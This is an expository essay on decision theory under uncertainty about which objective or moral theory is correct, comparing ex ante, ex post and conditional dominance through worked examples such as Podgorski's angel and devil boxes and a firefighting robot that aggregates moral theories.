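# Ex ante and ex post dominance when the correct objective is uncertain

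## What does dominance mean when an agent is unsure which objective is correct?

In decision theory, one option dominates another when it does better however the open questions turn out. Someone who finds a dominating option does not have to work out how likely each possibility is or how much is at stake. Decision theory mostly deals with open questions of fact, such as whether it will rain, but an agent can also be unsure which standard to judge the result by. A voter may hesitate between two moral theories, and an engineer between two reward functions, the formulas that score a machine's behaviour. Each candidate standard is an objective. An option that comes out ahead on every objective may be an easy choice, but that depends on what "comes out ahead" means when the facts are also uncertain.

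The simplest cases involve no uncertainty about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a diner, Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. Jane finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the dishes equally good, but also finds it plausible that animal welfare does matter, which would make the risotto better. The risotto is therefore better on one view and worse on neither. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that Jane would, in some sense, act inappropriately by ordering the foie gras, even if doing so is not in fact wrong.

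Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that an agent's beliefs about basic moral principles have no bearing on what the agent ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism. Weatherson objects that an agent guided by such beliefs makes a fetish of rightness and neglects the things that make acts right. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that a decent agent can care about both, and that even a fetishist can choose more rationally or less rationally given their beliefs. Dominance between objectives is of interest only if this reply succeeds and some sense of "should" depends on the agent's beliefs about standards as well as facts.

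### Objectives, states and credences

Suppose that Ruth's aunt is coming for an evening. Ruth's cousin has already booked a table somewhere, and Ruth can accept the booking or cook at home. She does not know what makes such a visit good. One objective, R1, scores the evening by how restful it is, and the other, R2, scores it by the food. Ruth also does not know whether her cousin booked a quiet tea room with poor food (state s1) or a noisy restaurant with excellent food (state s2). Her uncertainty about which objective is correct is separate from her uncertainty about which state is actual. Accepting the booking is a prospect, meaning an option whose outcome depends on the state.

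| Option and objective | Quiet tea room (s1) | Noisy restaurant (s2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the booking, scored on R1 (rest) | 8 | 0 |
| Accept the booking, scored on R2 (food) | 0 | 8 |
| Cook at home, scored on either objective | 5 | 5 |

R_i(a,s) is the score that objective i gives to option a in state s. Ruth's credences are her degrees of belief, between 0 and 1. She is unsure about both the objective and the state, so P(i,s) is her credence that objective i is correct and state s is actual. Summing P(i,s) over the states gives P(i), her credence that objective i is correct, and summing it over the objectives gives P(s), her credence that state s is actual. Her credence in state s on the supposition that objective i is correct is P(s | i) = P(i,s) / P(i). We assume that these credences stay the same whichever option she takes, which fails for an agent that can influence the facts or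 the objective.

The expected score of an option is the average of its scores, each weighted by a credence. With two sorts of credence about the state, there are two expected scores for each objective:

E_i(a) = Σ_s P(s) R_i(a,s), using overall credences;

C_i(a) = Σ_s P(s | i) R_i(a,s), using credences on the supposition that objective i is correct.

Whether these differ depends on how Ruth thinks the cousin chose. Suppose the cousin tossed a coin and Ruth has credence 1/2 in each objective. Then she has credence 1/4 in each of the four pairs. The state and the objective are independent, so P(i,s) = P(i)P(s) for every pair, and learning which objective is correct would not change her credences about the restaurant. On each objective, both formulas give the booking an expected score of 4 and cooking an expected score of 5.

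Suppose instead that the cousin has excellent judgement about visits. Ruth is certain that the cousin chose the tea room if rest is what counts and the noisy restaurant if food is. The pairs (R1, s1) and (R2, s2) now have credence 1/2 each, and the other two have credence zero. Her overall credence in each state is still 1/2, so E_i for the booking is still 4. But C_i is 8, because when Ruth supposes that a given objective is correct, she is sure that the cousin booked the place that scores well on it.

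Beliefs of this kind can arise in ordinary life. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski describes a friend, Ulrikke, who is wise about ethics and volunteers every Saturday for the cause she judges worthiest. Someone unsure which cause is worthiest should predict where she will be partly by considering which moral theory is true. Much of the formal work excludes such cases. In *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, for instance, Dietrich (2019) sets the probability of each pair of an outcome and a standard equal to the product of their separate probabilities. This assumes that the two are independent, which holds for the cousin who tosses a coin but not for the cousin with good judgement.

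Using expected scores also assumes that each objective ranks risky options by their average score. An objective could instead penalise risk. In one of Dietrich's examples, both candidate standards give an even chance of 4 or 0 a value of 1, although the average is 2. Several ways of taking an expected value across standards then give different results, because they differ in which risks they penalise. Some penalise risk that comes from the facts, some penalise risk that comes from doubt about the standard, some penalise both and some penalise neither. Dietrich proves that they all agree exactly when the agent is certain that the correct standard ranks risky options by their averages, a property named after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The definitions below assume that every objective has this property.

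### Before and after

To economists, evaluating an option ex ante means evaluating it before the uncertainty resolves, and ex post means after. A farmer may rightly prefer ex ante to insure a crop, then prefer ex post, after a good harvest, to have kept the premium. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, apply the distinction to the Pareto principle, the rule that society should respect unanimous individual preferences. The ex ante version applies this rule to whole prospects, while the ex post version applies it to the consequences in each state. The two versions can lead to different conclusions, since people may agree on a gamble while each hopes for a different result.

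Objectives here play the role that persons play in social choice. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, note the formal similarity between an agent who does not know which values are correct and the chooser in Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments, who does not know whose values he or she will have. But all the members of a society exist and have claims, whereas only one objective is correct, so the agent's credence in each objective has no obvious counterpart in the social case. Persons also have their own beliefs, while probabilities differ between objectives only because the agent's credences about the state may depend on which objective the agent supposes is correct.

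The agent may be uncertain about both the state and the correct objective. Ex ante dominance leaves the state uncertain but takes each objective in turn as if it were correct. In Dietrich's terms, it is empirically ex ante and normatively ex post.

Economists also recognize an interim stage between ex ante and ex post, when each person knows their own private information but not everyone else's. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes concepts of economic efficiency partly by the stage at which individuals' welfare is evaluated. Evaluating an option by an objective's expected value, supposing that objective is correct, resembles interim evaluation because the supposition plays the role of private information.

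### Four relations

"Every objective favours a over b" could mean any of four relations. In the table, an objective i is possible if P(i) > 0, and a state s is possible if P(s) > 0.

| Relation | In words | Condition for a over b | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superdominance | On every objective, the worst outcome of a beats the best outcome of b | min_s R_i(a,s) > max_s R_i(b,s) for every possible i, over all possible s | The other three relations |
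| Ex post dominance | a scores higher in every combination of objective and state that the agent thinks possible | R_i(a,s) > R_i(b,s) whenever P(i,s) > 0 | Conditional ex ante dominance; also ex ante dominance, if no pair of a possible objective and a possible state has credence zero |
| Ex ante dominance | a has the higher expected score on every objective, by overall credences | E_i(a) > E_i(b) for every possible i | Conditional ex ante dominance, if state and objective are independent |
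| Conditional ex ante dominance | a has the higher expected score on every objective, by credences on the supposition that it is correct | C_i(a) > C_i(b) for every possible i | Ex ante dominance, if state and objective are independent |

Each relation has a weaker form, in which a is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Jane's risotto dominates the foie gras in this weaker sense.

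The implications hold because a has a higher weighted average than b whenever a beats b in every state with positive weight. Ex post dominance therefore guarantees conditional ex ante dominance, because the weights P(s | i) are positive only for pairs the agent thinks possible, and a beats b in all of those. Superdominance guarantees everything else in the table, because any average of a's scores is at least a's worst score, which exceeds b's best.

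But ex post dominance does not guarantee ex ante dominance. When the cousin has good judgement, the booking beats cooking by 8 to 5 in both of the combinations that Ruth thinks possible, so it dominates ex post. By overall credences, it loses by 4 to 5 on both objectives, so cooking dominates ex ante. The two relations favour opposite choices for the same agent and the same scores because E_1 gives the noisy restaurant's restfulness score of 0 a weight of 1/2, even though Ruth has ruled out that the restaurant is noisy and R1 is correct. Podgorski's case of an angel's gift has this problem built in, and it sets up the argument over which relation the agent should trust.

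This reversal can occur only if the agent rules out some combinations of objective and state. If every combination has nonzero credence, a must do better in all of them to dominate ex post, so it also does better on any average. Dependence between state and objective does not by itself invalidate that inference.

When the state and the correct objective are dependent, the two kinds of ex ante dominance can disagree, even if no state-objective pair is ruled out. Suppose the cousin is right nine times in ten, so that the matching pairs have credence 0.45 each and the mismatched pairs 0.05 each. Accepting the booking now has a conditional expected score of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 on each objective, but its overall expected score is still 4. Cooking scores 5 on both measures. The booking therefore dominates under conditional ex ante dominance, and cooking dominates under ex ante dominance. Neither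 dominates ex post, since the booking scores 8 in a match and 0 in a mismatch. When state and objective are independent, P(s | i) equals P(s), so the two expected scores are equal. Podgorski suggests that writers on moral uncertainty had overlooked the difference because they had not considered cases of dependence.

Superdominance is rare in practice, and its name comes from the debate over whether to bet on God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* defines one act as superdominating another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best and it does strictly better in at least one state. The version in the table is stricter and applies the test to each objective separately. Unlike a state-by-state comparison, comparing worst with best stays reliable even if the choice of act changes how likely each state is. For example, a student might get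 a better mark by not revising, whether the exam is easy or hard, but still have reason to revise if revising makes the exam easy. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek has examined a series of increasingly strong versions of superdominance and argued that none makes the superdominating act rationally required.

### The three drugs

A different pattern can be mistaken for dominance. In a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor named Jill is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The encyclopedia scores a cure at 100, partial relief at 90 and death at −100. If B and C are equally likely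 to be the cure, each has an expected score of 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

Jill is unsure about the facts, but *Moral Uncertainty* describes a case in which a doctor is unsure about the objective. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. Giving it all to Anne yields 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte, who dies. Giving it all to Charlotte yields 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne. Splitting the vial yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Treating Anne alone scores 50 on both views, splitting scores 49 on the first and 98 on the second, and treating Charlotte alone scores 0 and 100. Splitting is second best on each view,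 but it has the highest expected score, 73.5, compared with 50 for treating either patient alone.

In a simpler example, the facts are known, so there is only one state and the scores vary only with the objective.

| Option | Score on R1 | Score on R2 | Expected score, credence 1/2 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First risky drug | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second risky drug | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

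The safe drug is not dominated, even though it is not the best option on either R1 or R2. To dominate it, a single alternative would have to beat it on both objectives, and neither risky drug does. Instead, a different drug beats it on each objective. In symbols, dominance requires that "there is an option b with R_i(b) > R_i(safe) for every i", which is false here. It is true only that "for every i there is an option b with R_i(b) > R_i(safe)".

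Treating "do not give the safe drug" as an option in its own right, one that is certain to be correct, does not rescue the argument, because a doctor can carry it out only by giving one of the risky drugs. Podgorski therefore limits the rule that an agent should do what she knows to be objectively right to acts that are not disjunctions of this kind. Tossing a coin between the risky drugs has an expected score of 0.5 on each objective, so the safe drug dominates it ex ante. No other mixture of the risky drugs beats the safe drug on both objectives, because giving the first with probability q has expected scores of q and 1 − q, which cannot both exceed the safe drug's 0.9.

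The case also counts against the rule of choosing the option most likely to be best, since the safe drug has no chance of being best. The safe drug is still worth choosing because it loses only 0.1 on either objective, while the other drugs risk a loss of 1. It has the highest expected score as long as the agent's credence in R1 is between 0.1 and 0.9.

Unlike dominance, that verdict requires an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim that a difference in score on one objective is larger or smaller than a difference on another. Adding up expected scores across R1 and R2 treats a point on one as worth a point on the other. (The aggregation theorems concern whether an agent who respects dominance is thereby committed to adding up scores.) Susan's two views at least share a unit, because they value human welfare alike and differ only over chimpanzees. Where nothing fixes the scale, the verdict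 can change with the choice of scale. If a point on R2 is worth ten points on R1, then with even credences the second risky drug has an expected score of 5 and the safe drug 4.95. Such rescaling cannot add or remove a dominance relation, because all four dominance relations compare options within one objective at a time, and multiplying an objective's scores by a positive number does not change their order.

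## If every objective favours an option, should the agent choose it?

For an agent who adds up expected scores, the answer is yes, provided that each objective's expectation uses her credences on the supposition that this objective is correct. Suppose she ranks options by

V(a) = Σ_i w_i P(i) C_i(a),

where C_i(a) is the conditional expected score of option a on objective i, and the weight w_i is a positive number that puts objective i on one scale with the others. Suppose also that P(i,s), her credence in each pair of an objective and a state, is the same whichever option she takes. Then for any two options,

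V(a) − V(b) = Σ_i w_i P(i) [C_i(a) − C_i(b)].

If a has conditional ex ante dominance over b, the bracket is positive for every possible objective. The weights and credences multiplying the brackets are also positive, so the sum is positive and a ranks above b, whatever the sizes of the weights. An agent can therefore be sure of this ranking even with no idea how a point on R1 compares with a point on R2. The same holds if a ties with b on some possible objectives and beats it on at least one.

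If even one possible objective gives b a higher conditional expected score than a, then b ranks above a when that objective has a large enough weight. So a ranks at least as high as b for all positive weights exactly when C_i(a) ≥ C_i(b) for every possible i.

The proof needs P(i,s) to be the same for both options so that each term for a can be compared with the term for b under the same objective. If choosing a made R1 more likely to be correct and choosing b made R2 more likely, the two options' scores would be weighted differently across objectives. Option a could then have a lower expected score than b despite scoring higher on every objective. This is a real risk for agents whose actions affect the objective they learn.

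Overall credences can break the result in a different way. The overall expected score can be split up according to which objective is correct:

E_i(a) = Σ_k P(k) Σ_s P(s | k) R_i(a,s).

When k = i, the inner sum is objective i's score for a in the states the agent expects if i is correct. When k is some other objective, it is i's score for a in the states she expects if i is wrong. She has no reason to care about the scores in this second case, because they come from an incorrect objective. If state and objective are independent, E_i equals C_i, and the proof also works for overall credences. If they are dependent, every objective can favour an option by overall credences even though the option is certain to be worse, as cooking was for Ruth when her cousin had excellent judgement.

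### The angel's box and the devil's box

Podgorski describes two cases in which this happens. In the first, an angel brings Heloise, an ethics professor, a boxed gift. The angel understands perfectly what is good and bad, and honestly tells her that something very good will happen if she opens the box. In the second, an equally knowledgeable and honest devil brings the box and tells her that something very bad will happen if she opens it. In both cases Heloise shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two rare creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Opening the box will release whichever is inside.

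Heloise has credence 1/2 in each of two theories of value. On theory A, releasing an azzip scores +1 and releasing a buzzip scores −2. On theory B, releasing an azzip scores −2 and releasing a buzzip scores +1. Leaving the box shut scores 0 on both. Podgorski suggests that theory A might be hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and suffering, and theory B preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied and frustrated preferences. Releasing an azzip would then produce one net unit of pleasure and two of frustrated preference, while releasing a buzzip would produce one net unit of satisfied preference and two of suffering.

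| | Angel's box | Devil's box |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that A is correct and the box holds an azzip | 1/2 | 0 |
| Credence that A is correct and the box holds a buzzip | 0 | 1/2 |
| Credence that B is correct and the box holds an azzip | 0 | 1/2 |
| Credence that B is correct and the box holds a buzzip | 1/2 | 0 |
| Expected score of opening on each theory, by overall credences | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected score of opening on each theory, supposing it correct | +1 | −2 |

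Given Heloise's overall credences, the angel's box is equally likely to hold either creature. Opening it has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on each theory, so leaving it shut dominates ex ante. But Heloise thinks only two combinations of theory and creature are possible, and opening the box scores +1 in both, so opening dominates ex post. As in Ruth's case, applying the overall credences to each theory gives weight to combinations that the agent has ruled out. Both theories favour leaving the box shut only because one scores the buzzip at −2 and the other the azzip. Economists call a related pattern spurious unanimity.

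Using overall credences happens to give the right answer for the devil's box, but the result is the same as before, −0.5, although opening this box is certain to score −2. Heloise's credences in the two theories and her credences about the creatures are the same in both cases, which differ only in how the two sets of credences are connected. A rule that takes the two sets separately therefore gives both boxes the same value, and Podgorski points out that changing the scores or adding an aversion to risk would not help.

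The problem affects several well-known proposals. One weights each theory's expected score by the agent's credence in that theory and adds up the results. Hedden called this rule "the only game in town" for people who take moral uncertainty into account, and it gives both boxes a score of −0.5. My Favourite Theory, on which the agent should follow the theory she finds most credible, also treats the boxes alike. So does the plain dominance principle, on which she should do whatever every theory she takes seriously recommends.

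Podgorski's repair is to use conditional expected scores instead, which turns the plain dominance principle into conditional ex ante dominance, or what he calls conditionalised dominance. Supposing theory A is true, Heloise is sure that the angel's box holds an azzip, so opening it scores +1. Supposing theory B is true, she is sure that it holds a buzzip, so opening it also scores +1. Opening the devil's box scores −2 under either theory. She should therefore open the angel's box and leave the devil's shut. The other rules can be repaired in the same way. For example, the credence-weighted sum becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the angel's box and −2 for the devil's. Where theory and fact are independent, the repaired rules give the same results as the originals, so Podgorski sees no reason for their defenders to resist the change. A rule that Sepielli proposed in 2009 already gave the right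 answers, because it weights each possible objective value of an act by the probability that it is the true one.

Like Ruth's cousin, the angel need not be infallible for the repair to matter. Suppose that, whichever theory is correct, Heloise has credence q that the box holds the creature that is good on that theory. Conditional on each theory, opening the box has an expected score of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2, which is positive when q is above 2/3. The overall expected score is −0.5 whatever q is. When q is between 1/2 and 2/3, theory and contents are dependent, but both ways of calculating favour leaving the box shut, so the two kinds of ex ante dominance can agree even without independence.

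### Does dominance bind the agent at all?

The validity result applies to agents who let their uncertainty about objectives affect their choices. Externalists such as Weatherson, Harman and Hedden deny that this uncertainty should affect choices. On their view, what Heloise ought to do depends on her credences about the facts and on the true theory of value, whatever she thinks of that theory. Podgorski stipulates that theory A is true, and then uses the two boxes to argue against the externalists.

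Heloise's credences about the creatures are the same in both cases, so a rule that depends only on those credences and theory A must treat the boxes alike. Under such a rule, she must either leave the angel's gift shut or open the devil's. If she maximises expected value on theory A, she leaves both shut.

To show that this is a mistake, Podgorski appeals to a principle that links two senses of "ought". What an agent objectively ought to do depends on how things really are, while what she subjectively ought to do takes account of her uncertainty. According to the principle, if she knows for certain that she objectively ought to do something, then she subjectively ought to do it. The subjective sense is needed only because people often cannot tell what is objectively right. Heloise can tell, because she knows that either theory A or theory B is correct and that she objectively ought to open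 the angel's box in both cases. Similar principles also support opening it. A fully informed and reasonable version of Heloise would open the box and advise her to do so, and Heloise would regret leaving it shut if she learned the truth. Podgorski allows that some of these principles may have exceptions. For instance, a fully informed adviser never needs to gather more evidence, but the person taking the advice might.

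An externalist could accept the odd verdict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but out of compassion he does not. Many readers admire him for it. Perhaps a good person responds to suffering and not to beliefs about what is right, and as far as Heloise can tell, either box may release a creature that causes suffering. Podgorski considers this the externalist's best reply, but thinks that the example does not fully support it. Huck's case may show that beliefs about rightness should not be a person's only motive, but not that they should count for nothing. The boxes can also be redescribed in terms of harm, fairness or respect, and it is hard to call concern about harming people a fetish. Heloise might be certain that opening the devil's box would harm someone, but unsure which theory of harm is correct and so which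 creature is inside.

The externalist could instead apply the same repair and use Heloise's credences on the supposition that the true theory is correct. This gives the correct values, +1 for the angel's box and −2 for the devil's. But Podgorski has another case where this rule fails. Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, and his friend Tom is confident of hedonistic utilitarianism, which in the story is true. Both boys think that a neighbour's locked-away book very probably contains all the moral truths. Tom proposes stealing it to settle the argument. He will be very pleased if the book supports his theory, and will go on a destructive rampage if it does not. On the supposition that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the book will almost certainly support Tom's theory and the theft will do nothing but good, so under the rule Huck should steal it. Huck, however, expects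 the theft to be seriously wrong and to set off the rampage. Podgorski argues that no sensible motive could lead Huck to go along with the plan.

One could also hold that a rational person is never uncertain about which moral theory is true. Heloise's indecision would then be irrational, and if she were rational she would know that the angel's box holds an azzip. Podgorski finds this hard to believe, because moral theory is difficult and rational people's intuitions conflict. Arguments for similar claims are also too weak to support it. Titelbaum, for example, argues that it is irrational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires. But Heloise may be uncertain about moral value rather than about what rationality requires, and she has no false belief about moral value, only divided credence.

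Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, agrees that Heloise should open the angel's box and argues that externalists can agree too. The two cases differ in who brought the gift and what the visitor said about it, and these are matters of fact. Heloise is certain that the angel is trustworthy, and if it is, opening the box has a value of +1. She can calculate this without considering the creatures or the theories.

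Robinson supports this with a parallel that involves no moral uncertainty. A friend who gives you pies you enjoy 90% of the time offers you one from a new bakery. You can see that it is either an azzi pie or a buzzi pie. One kind contains stew, worth +1, and the other contains exploding ink, worth −2, but you do not know which of two naming rules the bakery follows. The expected value of eating the pie is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. If the pie comes from an enemy who tricks you 90% of the time, the expected value is −1.7. Someone who mistakenly ignored who was offering the pie and gave each kind a probability of 1/2 would get −0.5 in both cases. On Robinson's account, Podgorski's calculation for the externalist leaves out the angel and the devil in the same way.

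The parallel is inexact because the bakery's naming rule is a fact, so everyone agrees that your uncertainty about it counts, and an azzi pie is worth +1 only under one of the rules. But externalists take the value of an azzip from the true theory and set aside Heloise's doubts about that theory. If theory A supplies the values, learning that the angel is trustworthy does not help, because Heloise still thinks a buzzip as likely as an azzip, and the average is still −0.5. Robinson gets +1 by valuing the gift by whichever theory is correct. Robinson recognises that the angel's honesty and words together imply something about value, that the gift is good, and asks why externalists should not use this. If they may, they reach the same choice as under conditionalised dominance and disagree only about the reason.

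Robinson also thinks some cases are harder. In one, you have an urgent message for Zoe, who is modelled on Podgorski's Ulrikke and is wise and volunteers on Saturdays. She is probably at a homeless shelter if relieving poverty matters most, and probably helping her new neighbours if relationships do. Externalists want your uncertainty about where Zoe is to affect what you ought to do. But that uncertainty comes from your uncertainty about morality, and if your credences in the moral theories changed, so would the place you ought to go. In another case, Tia wonders whether to let doctors enhance her child's intelligence, and believes that a new superintelligent AI knows which moral theory is true. Her uncertainty about what the AI would answer is uncertainty about a fact, but it is really her moral uncertainty in another form.

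Robinson offers externalists two ways to keep factual and moral uncertainty apart. In Tia's case, they can count uncertainty as moral whenever it results from uncertainty about a fundamental moral fact, even if it appears to be about something else. Heloise's uncertainty about which creature is in the box is then moral too, since she would know the creature if she knew the correct theory. In Zoe's case, externalists can say that an uncertainty is relevant only if the best procedure for deciding refers to it. The best procedure for delivering the message refers to where Zoe is likely to be, not to moral theories. Externalists who say this must concede that moral uncertainty can change what a person ought to do by changing her credences about the facts. Robinson concludes that cases like Heloise's do not refute externalism, but does not claim that externalism is true.

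### Picking out the objectives

Podgorski calculates with "theory A" and "theory B", while Robinson's calculation in effect uses "the theory the angel follows". The angel follows one of the same two theories, yet the expected scores differ. The same thing happens with people, as Mahtani (2020) shows in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. Mahtani argues that our credences about an object can depend on how we pick it out. For example, the ancient Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning. Since they did not know these were one planet, they could rationally believe things about Hesperus that they did not believe about Phosphorus.

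In Mahtani's main example, a doctor named Penelope has one dose of medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is delayed. Penelope thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, a half dose 4 and no dose 0. Penelope can give the dose to whoever arrived first, or split it.

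| Policy | Expected welfare of Alice and Belinda | Expected welfare of Ms Smith and Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first to arrive | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

Treating the first to arrive is better for both Alice and Belinda, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But when the same two women are identified as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, with the same policies and credences, treating the first to arrive is better for Ms Smith and worse for Ms Jones, so the principle favours neither policy.

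The same is true of Heloise's theories. By her overall credences, opening the angel's box has an expected score of −0.5 on theory A and −0.5 on theory B. If the theories are instead identified by their relation to the angel, opening is certain to score +1 on the theory the angel follows and −2 on the theory the angel rejects, since the creature that is good on one theory is bad on the other. Leaving the box shut scores 0 under either description, so it dominates ex ante when Heloise calls the theories A and B, but not when she describes them by what the angel thinks. Changing the description changes how the total score for opening is divided between the theories, but the total is −1 either way, just as the expected welfare from treating the first patient adds up to 10 either way.

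Mahtani argues that the principle cannot be restricted to "proper" ways of picking people out, such as "Alice" but not "the first to arrive". Suppose someone has tossed a coin and lost it under the sofa. Let "the F" mean Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails. The phrase looks contrived, but it refers to a real person, and we can name that person Frank. Someone who has seen the coin could supply photographs and stories about the F, until the decision-maker knew far more about the F than about Chris. Almost any uncertainty will produce rival descriptions like this, so the problem affects nearly every use of the principle.

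Mahtani considers two ways to complete the definition. The first counts a policy as superior if it is better for everyone under at least one way of picking people out. This nearly always amounts to choosing the larger total. Suppose a policy gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of welfare, and someone has rolled a die without showing the result. We can use the roll to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Under each description the expected welfare is 2, a sixth of the total. A policy with a larger total would then be better for everyone under these descriptions. A version for objectives would similarly turn dominance into a comparison of summed scores. That would require a common scale, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

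Mahtani prefers to count a policy as superior only if it is better for everyone under every way of picking people out. This reading is modelled on supervaluationism, a treatment of vague language. Applied to Heloise's theories with overall credences, it gives no verdict on the angel's box, which is better than the wrong verdict. It also gives no verdict on the devil's box. Opening that box scores −2 on the theory the devil believes to be correct and +1 on the other, so leaving it shut does not dominate under that description.

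On the stricter reading, some options that seem obviously superior no longer count as superior. Suppose a gamble gives Martha 9 or 0 with equal probability, a safe policy gives her 4, and Neil has 15 regardless. The gamble gives Martha an expected 4.5 and does not affect Neil. But it must also be no worse for the person who is Neil if Martha would win the gamble and Martha if she would lose. That person expects 7.5 under the gamble and 9.5 under the safe policy, so the gamble fails this test. Mahtani accepts this result and uses it in debates about equality. Luc Bovens's *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) opposes the appeal to supervaluationism.

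The problem is easier for objectives than for persons. Ms Jones is a real patient, so her loss counts whatever Penelope calls her. But the theory the angel rejects is certainly false, so Heloise can ignore its score of −2. Conditional ex ante dominance takes this into account, because it considers only objectives that might be correct and assumes each is correct in turn. If Heloise describes the theories by what the angel thinks, only one might be correct, and opening the box scores +1 on that one. If she calls them A and B, opening scores +1 on both, so she should open the box under either description.

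Conditional dominance can still appear or disappear when the description changes. Suppose Heloise has credence 0.9 that the angel follows the correct theory, whichever that is. Opening has a conditional expected score of 0.7 on both A and B, so it dominates. But opening scores +1 if the theory the angel follows is correct and −2 if the theory the angel rejects is correct, so neither option dominates under that description. The weighted sum is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. Because this sum is the same under every description, two descriptions can never produce conditional dominance in opposite directions, as long as the scores are on one scale. A name such as "theory A" has a practical advantage because it always stands for the same way of scoring outcomes. "The theory the angel follows" might be either theory, so an average score for it can mix points from A with points from B, which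 is meaningless without a common scale.

### When the credences vary with the option

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe machines that can reject an option even though every moral theory they use scores it higher than the alternative. These machines combine several theories, and the credence in each theory represents the share of people who support it. Szabo and Modgil argue that these credences should depend on the circumstances. For instance, a theory that requires predicting consequences should count for less when the machine lacks the time or computing power to predict them well. Because a theory may be reliable about one action and unreliable about another, they adjust the credences separately for each action.

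In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that many patients will need if a military blockade of the country continues, and the right room holds one unconscious patient. The robot uses two moral theories. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism uses rules where they exist and judges by consequences where they don't. A rule favours saving the patient, but no rule covers the insulin, so the robot must calculate the value of saving it. The left room scores one point higher under each theory.

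| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. For each room, Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 if the theory relies on the robot's poor predictions, then rescale the two credences to add up to 1. Both theories rely on predictions for the left room, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. Only act utilitarianism does for the right room, so its credence falls to about 0.13 and that of two-level utilitarianism rises to 0.87. The robot goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that an option that scores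 higher on every theory must rank higher overall.

The validity proof shows that the reversal comes from using different credences for the two rooms. With the same credences for both, the left would have won by exactly one point, whatever those credences were. Using different credences adds a second term to this margin, the change in each theory's credence multiplied by its score for the right room. For two-level utilitarianism this is (0.4 − 0.87) × 3, or about −1.41, which outweighs the one-point advantage. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a broad class of methods, those where changes in context can produce any set of credences and the ranking responds to credences roughly as an expected score does.

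Szabo and Modgil do not regard the violation as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of the best-known example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department of the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The departments' weights differed between men and women, just as the theories' weights differ between the two rooms.

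But the comparison also suggests a reason to doubt the robot's choice. According to the sure-thing principle, an agent should take an option if she would prefer it whichever way an uncertain question turned out. Simpson's paradox can look like a counterexample. Judea Pearl, on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016), replies that the principle requires actions not to change the sizes of the groups, and that a counterexample the statistician Colin Blyth constructed in 1972 violates this condition. The robot's choice of room does not change which moral theory is correct. If its credences are about correctness, they should be the same for both rooms, and the robot should prefer the left room.

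The reversal also depends on where each theory's zero is. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0, so the one-point gap between them stays the same. But with the same adjusted credences, the left room now has a weighted sum of 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. When both options share the same credences, moving a theory's zero changes both weighted sums by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. A robot that uses separate credences for each option therefore needs a reason for where it places the zero, as well as a common unit. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in the ways they describe.

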